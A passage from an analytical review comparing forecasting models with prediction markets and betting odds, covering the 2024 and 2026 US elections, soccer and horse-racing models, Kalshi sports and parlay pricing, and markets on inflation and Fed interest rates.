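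In the 24 House districts, Kalshi's score of 0.241 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have earned by pricing every race at 50 cents, and it beat FiveThirtyEight in only four. FiveThirtyEight also did better at forecasting which party would control the House, scoring 0.233 against 0.261 for Polymarket and 0.264 for Kalshi. But the district contracts opened only six days before the election and drew $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 each on average, so no trader could have made much money from FiveThirtyEight's advantage. Crane and Strumpf admit that the sample is too small to tell whether thin trading or chance explains Kalshi's poor result.

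The markets also leaned Republican in earlier elections. *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election*, written after the 2022 midterms, argues that this lean helped them in 2018 and 2020 but hurt them in 2022. Counting 2024, it helped in three of four elections. A coin flip would do at least that well 31% of the time, so the record doesn't show that traders know when to depart from the polls.

#### Accuracy across the platforms

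Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political contracts on Iowa, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

This measure is weak evidence of mispricing. If every contract on an exchange were correctly priced at 67 cents, the favored outcome would happen 67% of the time, and the exchange would look less accurate than one that listed only safe states. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many contracts on questions such as a candidate's exact margin or whether a speech would include a particular word. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these contracts were the least accurate, and that once Clinton and Huang accounted for the types of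 contract, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly and PredictIt was still more accurate than either.

Crane and Strumpf's scores seem to contradict this, because PredictIt's Brier score on the presidency was 0.219, worse than that of every other exchange they scored. Both results can be true because PredictIt's average price implied a 53% chance for Trump. A test that counts only which side of 50% the price was on gives 53% the same credit as 60%, but 53% gets a worse Brier score.

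Clinton and Huang's evidence that the markets were inefficient is harder to dismiss. Prices for the same presidential contract differed across exchanges, and their daily changes were only weakly related. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the Harris and Trump prices did not add up to $1. Small gaps can persist because of fees. In 2020, the two parties' contracts for Wisconsin on PredictIt added up to $1.03, but the exchange's 10% charge on profits made the extra 3 cents unprofitable to collect. The gaps in 2024, however, became more common in the last two weeks, when the most money was available to close them.

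The national presidential market was accurate but less efficient than the others, including the niche ones. Its price often rose and then fell back within days, which suggests that traders overreacted to news. An average of several days' prices may therefore be more reliable than the latest price.

### The 2026 midterms

On 6 November, *The New York Times* published the most useful comparison so far of the 2026 forecasts. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets performed no better than election forecasts for most of the race, but did better as election day approached and "forecasts and polling became stale."

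*The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster of 2026* (Morris, 2026) gives more detail. G. Elliott Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, which sells its polling data and forecasts, so he has an interest in the result. He says the *Times* compared Brier scores on individual races from 90 days before the election, and that FiftyPlusOne's model was the most accurate over the whole period, ahead of the other models and both large exchanges. He also concedes that the markets beat it on individual races in the final days, which matches the *Times*'s own summary and makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

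Even so, FiftyPlusOne's first place does not quite show that models in general beat the markets. Several models competed against two exchanges with nearly identical prices, so the best model had a good chance of finishing ahead of both. A reader in August would have had to know which model to trust, and the choice mattered because the models' final Senate forecasts differed widely.

Morris adds that FiftyPlusOne did better than the exchanges at forecasting control of Congress. Democrats won the House, and his model had given them a better chance than the exchanges did. It also gave them a better chance of winning the Senate than Kalshi or Polymarket did on every day from 1 August. Since the difference was always in the same direction, those three months of Senate forecasts count as one observation.

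Exchange prices were close to the models' forecasts for much of the campaign. In September, Yglesias (2026) noted in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that traders were perhaps slightly less optimistic about Democrats than Nate Silver's model. They still gave Democrats a better chance of winning a Senate seat in Texas or Alaska than they gave Republicans in Michigan. Yglesias concluded that prices added little to the polls, which fits the *Times*'s finding of rough equality.

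Good Judgment's human forecasters also beat Polymarket on the Senate races, although the company made this comparison itself. Kalshi likewise has an interest in its own claim that events it prices at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time (Fortune, 2026). Even if this is correct, an exchange can be well calibrated across all its contracts and still be poorly calibrated in one category, such as primaries.

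### Upsets in the primaries

Prediction markets gave high odds to several candidates who lost primaries in 2026. On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, describes two earlier misses. In May, Kalshi gave the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie about a 75% chance of winning his Republican primary, but he lost. In June, both exchanges gave the television personality Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he came third.

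Luana Lopes Lara, a founder of Kalshi, replied to critics of the Wisconsin forecast that "5% is not 0%." She is right that one upset doesn't refute the price. If the exchanges correctly priced twenty favorites at 95% in a primary season, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one lost.

The defeat of a 95% favorite is still stronger evidence than most single results. If a rival had given Hong an 85% chance in advance, Crowley's win would have been three times as likely under the rival's forecast (15% against 5%), so the odds that the rival was the better forecaster should triple. Trump's victory in 2024 changed the equivalent odds by a factor of only 1.2.

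The markets failed in Wisconsin, and no other method succeeded. The polls also pointed to an easy win for Hong, and traders may have relied on them without allowing for how unreliable they are. If polls typically miss the lead by 5 points, a lead of 8.2 points gives a 95% chance of winning. The typical miss is larger in a primary, because voters can't fall back on party loyalty and turnout is hard to predict. If it is 10 points, the same lead gives only a 79% chance.

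The exchanges' publicity has made these misses look worse. *An agentic experiment in Texas* (2026) reports that on the morning of the Texas Republican Senate primary, Polymarket announced that Ken Paxton was "projected" to win. He finished second. Polymarket also deleted a post about Wisconsin that had advertised Hong's chance as 96%. News organizations use "projected" for races whose results are no longer in doubt, but a price of 96 cents implies that one such favorite in 25 will lose.

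Traders also did poorly on several foreign elections. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article on supposed long shots who won in Brazil and Serbia. It adds that traders appeared to have misjudged who would be Israel's next prime minister, and still disagreed about it three days after the vote. A list of famous misses can't show how often favorites lose.

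### Visibility

The 2024 results suggest that models are most likely to beat markets in races that few people follow. Barnard College (2025), where Sethi teaches, explains that many informed people bet on the presidency and fewer bet on smaller races. Crane and Strumpf count $168 million of purchases in Kalshi's two main presidential contracts in 2024, about 700 times the total for the 24 House districts.

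That concentration continued in 2026. AC Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that, three months before the midterms, four congressional races had each drawn several times more money than any of the rest. They were the Senate races in Texas, Maine and Michigan and the race for Kentucky's 4th District, where Massie, one of the year's best-known mispriced favorites, lost his primary.

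Clinton and Huang provide stronger evidence against a simple link between money and accuracy. In their data, contracts with more trading were no more accurate once they accounted for the type of event. Models might therefore have an advantage in House races for a different reason. Many districts have few or no polls, but a model can estimate their results from past elections, national polls and similar districts. Doing this well for 24 districts at once is tedious by hand and easy to automate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare heavily and lightly traded districts with similar polling, which nobody appears to have done.

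### Polling quality

Good polls help both models and markets. In a conversation summarized by Morris, Sethi argued that traders depend on polls and that prices would become more volatile and less accurate if public polling became scarce. So a lack of polls is not in itself a reason to prefer a market, which the primaries also suggest.

The markets' advantage with one-of-a-kind events was clearer when Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 race. Morris notes that forecasters needed a few weeks to update their models, while market prices gave a probability throughout. The accuracy of those probabilities is hard to judge, but there were few other forecasts to compare them with during those weeks.

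Whether models or markets forecast an election better depends most on whether the polls all miss in the same direction. In 2022 the polls were accurate on average, and FiveThirtyEight beat the markets. In 2024 they underestimated Trump, and the markets did better because they had given him a higher chance than the models did. A trader who could predict the direction of the polling error would regularly beat the models, but in 2022 the markets priced in a Republican surprise that didn't happen.

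### Time before the vote

The evidence conflicts on whether models do better early or late in a race. In 2020 the market scored better than *The Economist*'s model in the spring, especially in April, and the model scored better from September. In 2026 the models were at least as good as the markets for most of the race, but the markets were better at the end.

The 2020 pattern may have little to do with timing. In April the model gave Biden a lower chance than PredictIt's prices implied in all 13 states, but by the eve of the election it gave him a higher chance in 12. Biden won eight of the 13, so the forecast more favorable to him tended to score better in both periods. A similar effect could explain part of the models' good results in the fall of 2026, when FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats higher chances than the exchanges did.

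The markets also had different rules. In 2020, PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. Its daily volume grew a thousandfold during the campaign, and some of the new money came from people convinced that Trump couldn't lose. The limit kept well-informed traders from doing much to offset those bets. Kalshi and Polymarket had no comparable limit in 2026, so a late mistake by small bettors was easier to correct.

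A more basic reason to expect markets to do well in the last few days of a campaign is that their prices are newer forecasts than the models' final updates. Models soon run out of new data once pollsters publish their final surveys, while traders can still react to early-vote counts and local reporting through the last night.

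## Sports and horse racing

Sports provide the best statistical test of models against markets because they offer thousands of similar events that finish quickly and have undisputed results. The top soccer leagues of England, Germany, Spain and Italy play about 1,450 matches a year. That is nearly enough to show that a model that correctly estimates a 65% chance is better than a market whose price implies 60%. If every presidential election had 13 competitive states, as in 2020, it would take more than four centuries to collect as many state results.

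Soccer is also hard to forecast because low scores and draws leave matches uncertain even between unequal teams, and relevant news keeps arriving until kickoff (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-SoccerArena*).

### Elo ratings and betting odds

The standard simple model is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each team has a number that rises when it does better than expected and falls when it does worse. Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, tested Elo ratings on 14,931 matches from the four leagues and two European club competitions between 2007 and 2017. If the home team's rating is H and the away team's is A, the home team's expected result is

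e = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − H − 80) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The 80 points are for home advantage. After the match, the home team's rating changes by k(a − e), where a is the actual result, and the away team's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. For two equally rated teams e is 0.61, so with k = 14 the home team gains 5.4 points for a win and drops 8.6 for a loss. A regression on past matches then converts the gap between two ratings into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win.

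Bookmakers' odds also need converting to probabilities. Odds of 1.85 on a home win return $1.85 for every dollar staked if the home team wins, so without a profit margin they would imply a probability of 1/1.85, or 54%. If the odds on the draw and the away win are 3.50 and 4.20, the three implied probabilities add up to 106.4%, which was also the average total in these data. Wunderlich and Memmert removed the bookmaker's margin by dividing each probability by the total, which here gives 51%, 27% and 22%.

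They used the first two seasons to establish the ratings, the next three to fit the regression and the last five to score the forecasts. The loss in the table is the log score in base 2 with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Assigning each outcome a one-third chance would produce a loss of 1.585.

| Forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Betting odds | 1.380 |
| Elo, updated with the odds of earlier matches | 1.391 |
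| Elo, updated with goals | 1.401 |
| Elo, updated with results | 1.403 |

Compared with giving every outcome an equal chance, an Elo formula that uses only past scores improves forecasts about nine-tenths as much as the odds do. The remaining gap is small, but with this many matches it is very unlikely to be luck. The comparison even slightly favors Elo, because Wunderlich and Memmert chose the parameter k using the same matches on which they tested the forecasts.

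The second row of the table is the most surprising because this version of Elo doesn't use match results. After each match, it updates the ratings as though the teams had performed exactly as the odds predicted, and it still beats the versions that use results. For example, Borussia Dortmund was last in the German league in February 2015, and its results-based rating had fallen by almost 100 points, while its odds-based rating had barely moved. Dortmund recovered and finished second and third in the next two seasons. Wunderlich and Memmert picked this example because it was striking, but the scores in the table also indicate that the odds before a match are a better measure of a team's quality than a single result, which involves a lot of luck.

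#### Why the odds usually win

Ratings change only after matches, so they miss injuries, line-ups and motivation. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis*, a 2025 paper on rating players from past odds, describes how the odds on an injured player's match are a poor guide to the player's normal ability and distort the ratings. Wunderlich and Memmert also cite a comparison of eleven tennis models, none of which beat the odds on singles matches.

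Bookmakers have their own analysts and models, and they lose money if their odds are wrong. They also adjust the odds as customers bet, so the odds come to reflect some of what professional bettors know. Closing odds, the last before the start, have had the most time to adjust. Wunderlich and Memmert used average pre-match odds, which weren't necessarily closing odds, so Elo's disadvantage against closing odds may be larger than they found.

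Their method of removing the margin may also have understated the odds' accuracy. It assumes that bettors lose the same percentage on every outcome, but they usually lose more on longshots. In *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) studied odds from five bookmakers on 90,014 soccer matches. They lowered each implied probability by the same number of standard errors, which takes proportionally more from longshots. For most of the bookmakers, this produced more accurate forecasts than existing conversion formulas. If a model only narrowly beats badly converted odds, its advantage may come entirely from the conversion rather than from any error by the bookmaker.

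Language models have come close to the odds without any specialized soccer data. Schröder and colleagues had seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The closest model effectively tied the closing odds, with a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498. This score adds up the squared errors on all three outcomes, so giving each outcome an equal chance would score 0.667. Web search improved the models' scores by 0.023, but a model that searches the web can find the odds, so some of its accuracy may come from the market. The seven models made very similar forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.94. Before the tournament, every model under every set of conditions picked Portugal to win a group that Colombia won.

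### Benter's horse-racing model

The best-known case of a model beating a betting market comes from Hong Kong's racetracks. They use parimutuel betting, in which all bets go into a pool, the track takes a cut, and the winning bettors share the rest. The odds therefore depend on how the public has divided its money. If 20% of the pool is on a horse and the track takes 19%, a winning $1 bet returns 0.81 / 0.20, or $4.05. The horse's true chance of winning must be at least 24.7% for the bet to break even, so a model that is only slightly better than the public will lose money.

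In *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2008, first published in 1994), Benter describes how he overcame this. He started from a type of model that Bolton and Chapman had fitted to 200 races in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* (1986). The model gives each horse a score based on factors such as recent form, the jockey and the weight carried, then converts the scores in each race into probabilities that add up to 1. Benter fitted and tested his version on about 2,000 races.

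However good the data, such a model lacks inside information. The summary by cyda (2020), *Bill Benter (1994) Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, mentions secret workouts, the trainer's intentions and whether the horse ate its breakfast. People who know these things bet on them, so the odds contain information that the model can't get. Benter therefore used a second regression to combine the model with the odds:

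cᵢ = fᵢ^α · πᵢ^β / Σⱼ fⱼ^α · πⱼ^β

Here fᵢ is the model's probability for horse i, πᵢ is the public's probability and cᵢ is the combined estimate. The sum covers every horse in the race. The regression fits α and β to past results, using model probabilities for races not used to build the model.

Benter measured fit with a version of R² based on log scores, where 0 means giving every horse the same chance and 1 means perfect prediction. The public's odds scored 0.1218, his model 0.1245 and the combination 0.1396. The model and the public were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, so combining them improved the predictions.

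A made-up race with three horses shows why the combination could make money when neither input was enough. The public gives the horses 20%, 50% and 30% chances of winning, and the model gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. With α and β both set at 0.5, the combined estimate for the first horse is 29%. A bettor who trusted the model alone would expect $1.62 back for each dollar staked on that horse, but the combined estimate implies $1.17. That is still a good bet, but under the Kelly criterion the bettor would stake only 6% of their wealth at a 29% chance, compared with 20% at a 40% chance. If 29% is right, repeatedly staking 20% would shrink the bettor's wealth by about 2% per race.

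Some bets look profitable under the model's estimate but not under the combined one. If the model had given the same horses chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, a bet on the first would have appeared to offer an expected profit of 21%. The combined estimate would be 24.7%, at which the bet only breaks even. Among the horses with a much higher chance under the model than under the public odds, there are many whose chances the model overestimates. A bettor who ignores the odds when estimating chances will back all of them.

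Benter used the method on about 470 races a year and made money in four of five seasons, losing around 20% of his starting capital in the other. He staked only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommended. Developing a model with an advantage took five person-years, and making the operation highly profitable took another five.

Large pools were essential because a parimutuel bet worsens its own odds. Suppose bettors have put $1 million on the made-up race above, with $200,000 of it on the first horse. The bet with the highest expected profit is about $22,000, and that profit is only $1,800. A bet of $46,000 would lower the odds enough to reduce the expected profit to zero. Bettors staked more than $10 million on a typical Hong Kong race, so Benter could bet far more before his own bets eliminated his expected profit.

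### Using bookmakers' odds against them

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, averaged the soccer odds of up to 32 bookmakers instead of trying to forecast matches better than the bookmakers did. They then looked for a bookmaker offering much higher odds than the rest. A bookmaker may offer higher odds to attract customers, or to balance its risk when too many people have bet on the other side.

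They first checked the average odds against the results of 479,440 matches played between 2005 and 2015. The inverse of the average odds followed the actual frequencies very closely, but was about 3 to 6 percentage points too high because of the bookmakers' margin. Their rule was to bet when

highest odds > 1 / (p − 0.05)

where p is the inverse of the average odds. If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, p is 50% and the rule requires odds above 2.22. Home wins at that price happened about 46.6% of the time, so a bet at 2.22 would return roughly $1.035 per dollar.

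| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Odds 1–5 hours before kickoff, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Practice bets without money, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

Random bets at the best available closing odds lost 3.3%, so the profit in the first test didn't come just from taking the best odds. That profit is still somewhat inflated, because Kaunitz and colleagues chose the 0.05 threshold based on its performance on past data. The second test avoids this problem but assumes that a bettor could get every price. When the researchers began practice betting, about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed on the bookmaker's website.

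The real bets earned $957.50. The real and practice bets together returned 6.2%, and random betting would have done at least that well about one time in 11, so most of the evidence that the rule worked comes from the simulations.

Even a successful rule would have been hard to use for long. Within a few months of the first real bets, bookmakers began to review wagers by hand, reject them or cut the permitted stake. Kaunitz and colleagues were trying to bet $50 at a time, but one bookmaker offered to accept only $1.25, and they gave up. They call the market rigged and argue that governments should either ban these restrictions or make bookmakers admit to them.

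The strategy relied on the average odds being accurate and bet only against bookmakers whose odds deviated from that average, so it doesn't show that a model can beat the betting market as a whole.

#### Bookmakers and exchanges

A bookmaker takes the other side of every bet, so a customer who wins regularly costs it money. Refusing that customer's bets avoids the loss and lets the bookmaker keep offering a generous price to everyone else. On an exchange such as Betfair or Kalshi, a winning customer's profit comes from other traders, and anyone can accept an unusually good price until it is gone.

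A simulated profit at bookmakers' odds may last for years because nobody can collect much of it. The same profit on a betting exchange is harder to explain without fees, limits or a shortage of informed traders.

### Calibration of sports contracts on Kalshi

Sports prices on Kalshi are well calibrated near the event. Le examined 43.2 million sports trades up to the end of 2025 and found a calibration slope between 0.90 and 1.10 for trades within 48 hours of resolution. The slope rose to 1.24 for trades between a week and a month before resolution, and to 1.74 beyond a month. With a slope of 1.74 and no other error, contracts priced at 70 cents would pay out 81% of the time. Many contracts traded a month ahead are presumably on championships and other season-long results, so contract type may explain part of the change.

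*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) looks more closely at the hours around a game, using 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of US professional basketball, baseball and hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the end of the game. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope jumped to 1.62 in basketball, 2.05 in baseball and 4.56 in hockey. Hockey contracts that traded between 10 and 40 cents then almost never paid out.

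Moshrefi suggests that traders who are losing late in a game overpay for the leading team to limit their losses, but a slope above 1 means that the leading team was underpriced.

A simpler explanation is the way the study measures time. It groups trades by how long before the end of the game they took place, but nobody knew when the game would end while they were trading. Suppose a hockey team is one goal behind with five minutes to play and its contract costs 20 cents. If the team fails to score, the game ends on schedule and the trade falls in the last ten minutes. If it ties the game, overtime can delay the end long enough to move the same trade into an earlier group. The last group therefore excludes many of the comebacks, and its 20-cent contracts rarely win even if 20 cents was the right price. Baseball has a similar problem, because a late rally makes the inning longer. Grouping trades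 by inning or by the time left on the game clock would show how much of the error is real.

### Parlays

Moshrefi's findings on parlays don't have this timing problem. The study compares the price of a parlay with the product of the prices of its parts, or legs. If three unrelated teams each have a 60% chance of winning, a contract that pays $1 only if all three win should cost 0.6³ dollars, or 21.6 cents. The sample covers 12,639 trades over 15 days. Each parlay's legs came from different games, had between half an hour and four hours left, and had traded individually within the previous five minutes.

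Parlays with two, three or four legs typically cost almost exactly the product of the legs' prices. The median price was 1% above that product for five legs, 7% for eight, 22% for ten and 31% for eleven, although fewer than 70 trades had eleven legs. Eleven legs at 70 cents each multiply to 2.0 cents, which a 31% markup raises to 2.6 cents. A buyer at that price has a 2% chance of winning $1 and loses almost a quarter of the stake on average, before fees.

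Parlays won less often than the markup alone would predict. Those priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. The average markup across the whole sample was only about 3%, or less than 1 cent on a 30-cent parlay. Moshrefi treats both results as signs of the same overpricing, but the markup is too small to explain most of the shortfall in wins. Many parlays probably included the same popular teams, so two bad weeks for those teams could have lowered the win rate by several points. The comparison with leg prices is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who won.

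A trader can therefore beat the price of a long parlay with a one-line statistical model that multiplies the market's own prices.

### What gave the winning models their advantage

Benter's comparison of two forecasts helps explain why some models add information to the odds and others don't. One forecast came from a simple model with nine factors, and the other from counting the picks of about 48 newspaper tipsters. On 2,313 races, they were almost equally accurate, with R² values of 0.1016 and 0.1014, and both were less accurate than the public's odds, at 0.1237. Combining the model with the odds raised R² to 0.1327, while combining the tipsters' picks with the odds raised it only to 0.1239. The tipsters added less because bettors had already read their picks, whereas few bettors had run regressions on years of race records.

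Elo ratings for soccer have the same weakness as the tipsters, since they rely on past scores that everyone in the market knows. Parlay buyers could multiply the prices of the legs, but judging by the markup, many don't bother or are happy to pay extra for a large possible payout. In Kaunitz and colleagues' case, a single bookmaker was slow to bring its odds into line with the others.

These advantages are also small relative to luck, so they are useful only to someone who can bet many times. At the odds Kaunitz and colleagues typically took, an average return of 3.5% would be two standard errors above zero after about 4,200 bets. Their simulation included more soccer bets than that in every year.

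## Economic data, interest rates and weather

Economic data offer far fewer chances to test a forecast than sports do. The US government publishes consumer price inflation 12 times a year, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) normally decides on interest rates eight times a year. Temperature contracts, by contrast, have a new result in every city every day.

Contracts on economic data, interest rates and weather come in sets that cover a series of thresholds or ranges, and the prices in a set together give a probability distribution. In July 2025, for example, Kalshi traders paid 40 cents for a contract on the Fed's rate being above 4% after its December meeting, and 22 cents for one on the rate being above 4.25%. These contracts use the top of the Fed's target range, so the 18-cent difference implies an 18% chance of a range from 4% to 4.25%. Researchers can calculate the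 expected value of the whole distribution and compare it with a point forecast.

### The Federal Reserve staff study

In a Federal Reserve staff working paper, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) built these distributions from Kalshi trades and scored them against results since 2022. For inflation and unemployment, the benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus of professional economists. For the Fed's rate, it was fed funds futures, which pay according to the average overnight rate between banks in a given month. The first benchmark is a survey and the second is another market, so neither is a statistical model.

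The table shows average absolute errors on the day of the release or decision, in percentage points.

| Forecast target | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Fed's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

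Kalshi tied with the economists on core inflation and unemployment and did somewhat better on headline inflation. That advantage is not very secure. Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons across the three economic series, using two measures of error, and three were significant at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about two. Bloomberg also collects its forecasts over the final week before a release, while the Kalshi prices come from the day of the release, so traders may have had newer information.

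Kalshi's perfect record on Fed decisions has attracted the most attention, but its advantage over other forecasters comes from one meeting. In September 2024, the Fed cut its rate by half a point, which Kalshi traders had considered more likely than a quarter-point cut. According to Fortune (2026), the other forecasters got only that decision wrong during the period.

The comparison with futures is also uneven because a futures price gives an average, while Kalshi's perfect score was for its median and most likely value. Suppose traders in both markets see a 60% chance of a half-point cut and a 40% chance of a quarter-point cut. The average is a 0.40-point cut. If the Fed then cuts by half a point, the average is off by 0.10 points and the most likely value is exactly right, even though both come from the same beliefs. Kalshi's own average had the same mean absolute error as futures and a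 slightly worse root-mean-square error (0.03 against 0.02), which penalizes large misses more.

Kalshi had no clear advantage about 150 days before a meeting either. Its errors were very similar to those in the New York Fed's survey of market professionals.

Kalshi's supporters also cite the Fed's July 2026 meeting. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that futures implied a two-thirds chance that the Fed would leave rates unchanged, and that Kalshi's price was up to 10 points higher. The Fed did leave rates unchanged, but that outcome was at most 1.15 times as likely under Kalshi's forecast as under the futures forecast, so it is even weaker evidence for Kalshi than Trump's win in 2024.

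Kalshi's clearest contribution is that its prices give a full probability distribution. Futures give only an average, and a survey may be weeks old. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) found that Kalshi's expected inflation stayed close to the Reuters poll of economists, but that recent inflation news changed the shape of the distribution around it. A central banker can use these prices to estimate the chance of unusually high inflation each day, and no options market provides such an estimate for core inflation or unemployment.

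### The auctions of 2002–2005

Banks had tried a similar market two decades earlier. In October 2002, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began holding auctions of "economic derivatives", which paid $1 if a statistic fell within a stated range. The auctions pooled bets as a racetrack does. *Macroeconomic Derivatives* (Gürkaynak and Wolfers, 2007) studied 153 data releases up to July 2005, covering job growth, new unemployment claims, retail sales and a survey of manufacturers.

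The auction forecasts beat the average of about 30 professional forecasters on all four series. Across all the releases, the auction errors were about 5% smaller, a difference that could be luck. Gürkaynak and Wolfers found stronger evidence when they used both forecasts in a regression to predict the published figure. The market forecast had a weight of 1.25 and the survey had a weight of −0.24, with standard errors of about 0.3, so the survey added no detectable information beyond the market forecast.

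The auctions usually took place on the morning of the release, up to a week after the survey. Controlling for changes in stock and bond prices between the survey and the auction barely changed the results, although those price changes reflect only some of the news from that period.

The study also tested whether simple models could predict the forecasters' errors from earlier errors, the forecasts themselves and recent financial data. The models could predict the survey's errors in three of the four series, but the market's errors only for unemployment claims, which had the least trading. These results suggest that it was easier to build a model that improved on the economists' forecasts than on the auction price.

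### Inflation nowcasts

A nowcast estimates a statistic for the current or just-completed period before the official release. The Cleveland Fed publishes a well-known one for inflation. Its model extrapolates core and food inflation from recent months and adds an estimate for gasoline based on daily oil prices and weekly pump prices. The nowcast can be tested against prediction markets, but so far there have been very few releases on which to compare them.

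*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) compared this nowcast with the monthly inflation rate implied by Polymarket prices. The market was closer to the official figure for December 2025 and February 2026. Both missed the January figure, in opposite directions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a result more favorable to the model in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*. They simulated a trader who, every hour before a release, bet $1 on the Polymarket range that contained a forecaster's latest estimate. A trader following the Cleveland Fed's nowcast won all 375 bets on inflation, for a return of 91.5%. The winning ranges must therefore have cost about 52 cents on average, so Polymarket traders were far from certain about results that the nowcast predicted correctly every time.

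This is the clearest win for a published model in these economic markets, but the 375 bets depended on only two inflation figures. If the true chance was 52% each time, a forecaster who picked those ranges had a 27% chance of being right both times. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the other study's finding for February, because a nowcast can fall in the winning range and still be further from the official figure than the market's average.

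Zhao and colleagues also tested four language models with web search, including GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. All four did worse than the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus on inflation. On economic growth, three of them earned more than a trader following the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but a trader following the New York Fed's nowcast earned the most. In one test period, all 1,423 of GPT-5's bets on growth depended on the same quarterly figure.

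The Cleveland Fed's 2021 nowcasts show the danger of extrapolating from recent months. According to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), monthly inflation that year averaged 6.9% at an annual rate, while the nowcasts averaged 4.5%. The Survey of Professional Forecasters did worse, at 3.9%. Kalshi listed its first inflation contract only in June 2021, so there is no way to know whether its traders would have noticed the change sooner.

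### Risk premiums

Even if every trader knows the true probability, the price can differ from it because of a risk premium, the part of a price that reflects how much a dollar is worth in the outcome that pays. For example, people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back because it pays when they need the money.

Let p be the true chance of an event, m₁ the value of an extra dollar if it happens and m₀ the value of an extra dollar if it doesn't. A buyer gives up the price in both cases and receives $1 only if the event happens. The trade is worth exactly what it costs when

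price × [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p·m₁

so

price = p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

If m₁ = m₀, the price equals p. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and would make traders so much richer that an extra dollar would be worth only half as much to them. The price is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 cents. If the event were instead a disaster that doubled the value of a dollar, the price would be about 33 cents. The odds implied by the price are the true odds multiplied by m₁/m₀, so someone who knows that ratio can divide by it to recover the true odds.

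A premium this large requires a big change in wealth. Under the utility function used in the profitability test, an extra dollar is worth w^(−ρ) to a trader with wealth w. For a fairly cautious trader, with ρ = 5, wealth must rise by 15% to halve the value of an extra dollar. Gürkaynak and Wolfers found that when job growth beat the market's forecast by a typical amount, stocks rose by only 0.37%. If all of a trader's wealth rose by that much, a contract with a 20% chance of paying out would cost 19.7 cents rather than 20. Traders can therefore ignore the risk premium on most single data releases, though not necessarily on contracts about a deep recession.

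Diercks and colleagues found weak signs of a risk premium on Kalshi. Low inflation and unemployment figures occurred slightly more often than prices implied, as would happen if traders overpaid for protection against bad news. But traders could also have been too pessimistic about this period. For 2025 as a whole, Kalshi prices implied much higher chances of inflation above 4% and of a shrinking economy than professional forecasters gave. The forecasters had no money at stake, so their answers contained no risk premium, but they may also have held different beliefs from Kalshi's traders.

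#### Correcting fed funds futures

Interest-rate futures have a longer record of this kind of error. In a 2008 paper, Monika Piazzesi and Eric Swanson showed that fed funds futures had on average predicted higher rates than the Fed later set. The gap was larger when the economy was weak, and data available at the time, such as employment growth, helped predict it.

A simple model can use this pattern to correct the price. It fits past gaps to the equation

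futures rate − actual rate = a + b · employment growth

and subtracts the predicted gap from today's futures rate. With made-up values of a = 0.4 and b = −0.1, a futures rate of 3% becomes a forecast of 2.9% when employment is growing by 3% a year, and 2.7% when it is growing by 1%. The model does not need its own theory of what the Fed will do. It takes the market's forecast and removes a predictable error.

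Futures predict rates that are too high, which is surprising at first. Rates usually fall in recessions, when most people value an extra dollar more, so a contract that pays when rates fall should be expensive, and futures should predict rates that are too low. But the traders who set the price may not be typical. Diercks and colleagues suggest that large institutions holding bonds, which lose value when rates stay high, pay extra to insure against that outcome. Alternatively, traders may have been slow to realize how far the Fed would cut in a downturn, in which case the gap was a forecasting mistake. The correction works in either case, as long as the pattern continues.

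### Tomorrow's high temperature

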